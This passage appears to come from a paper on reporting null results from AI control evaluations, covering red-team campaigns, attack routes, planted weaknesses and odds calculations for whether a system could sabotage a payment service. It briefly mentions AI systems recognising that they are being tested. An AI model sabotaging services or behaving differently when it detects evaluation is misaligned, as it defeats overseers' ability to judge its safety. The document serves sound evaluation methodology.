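Kaur looked at nine public documents about AI models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact numbers can mislead if they count different things. Anthropic collected five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 test prompts and reported that four prompts, about 1.2%, got an unusually harmful answer. Nobody outside the company can work out the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

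For a null result in a control evaluation, readers need at least the following:

- the exact harm and the version of the system under test
- the routes on the map, and which of them the team tried competently
- the number of independent campaigns and every success, including those against earlier versions
- what the team knew, what feedback it got and how much effort it spent
- how many planted weaknesses it found on each route
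- the estimate or upper limit for $q_0$, and the reasoning behind it
- the cost ratio and starting odds, which the developer should fix before the test
- any signs that the system recognised the test

Once evaluators have done the work, they can publish most of this with little extra effort. The positive controls take the most work, and a developer who skipped them should say so.

A report would overclaim if it said, "Our red team made 3,000 attempts and never succeeded, so the AI system cannot stop the payment service." The number of attempts doesn't show how many campaigns the team ran, and readers can't tell whether this team ever finds attacks that work. The conclusion also covers every route, including those nobody tried.

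The evidence might instead support this statement: "In three independent campaigns against version 12, no team stopped payments for more than an hour. The same teams found 27 of 30 weaknesses planted on routes A and B. Nobody tested route D." A developer can add how far the result shifts the odds that the system is safe, as long as the assumptions are given with the number. If every unsafe system can be attacked through route A or B, and $q_0$ is 0.1, the estimated shift is 729-fold. If half of unsafe systems can be attacked only through route D, the shift is at most twofold.

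The second version will disappoint readers who hoped to learn that the system is safe, but the developer can use it to decide what to do next. They can test route D with a team that knows it well, or remove the permission the route depends on.
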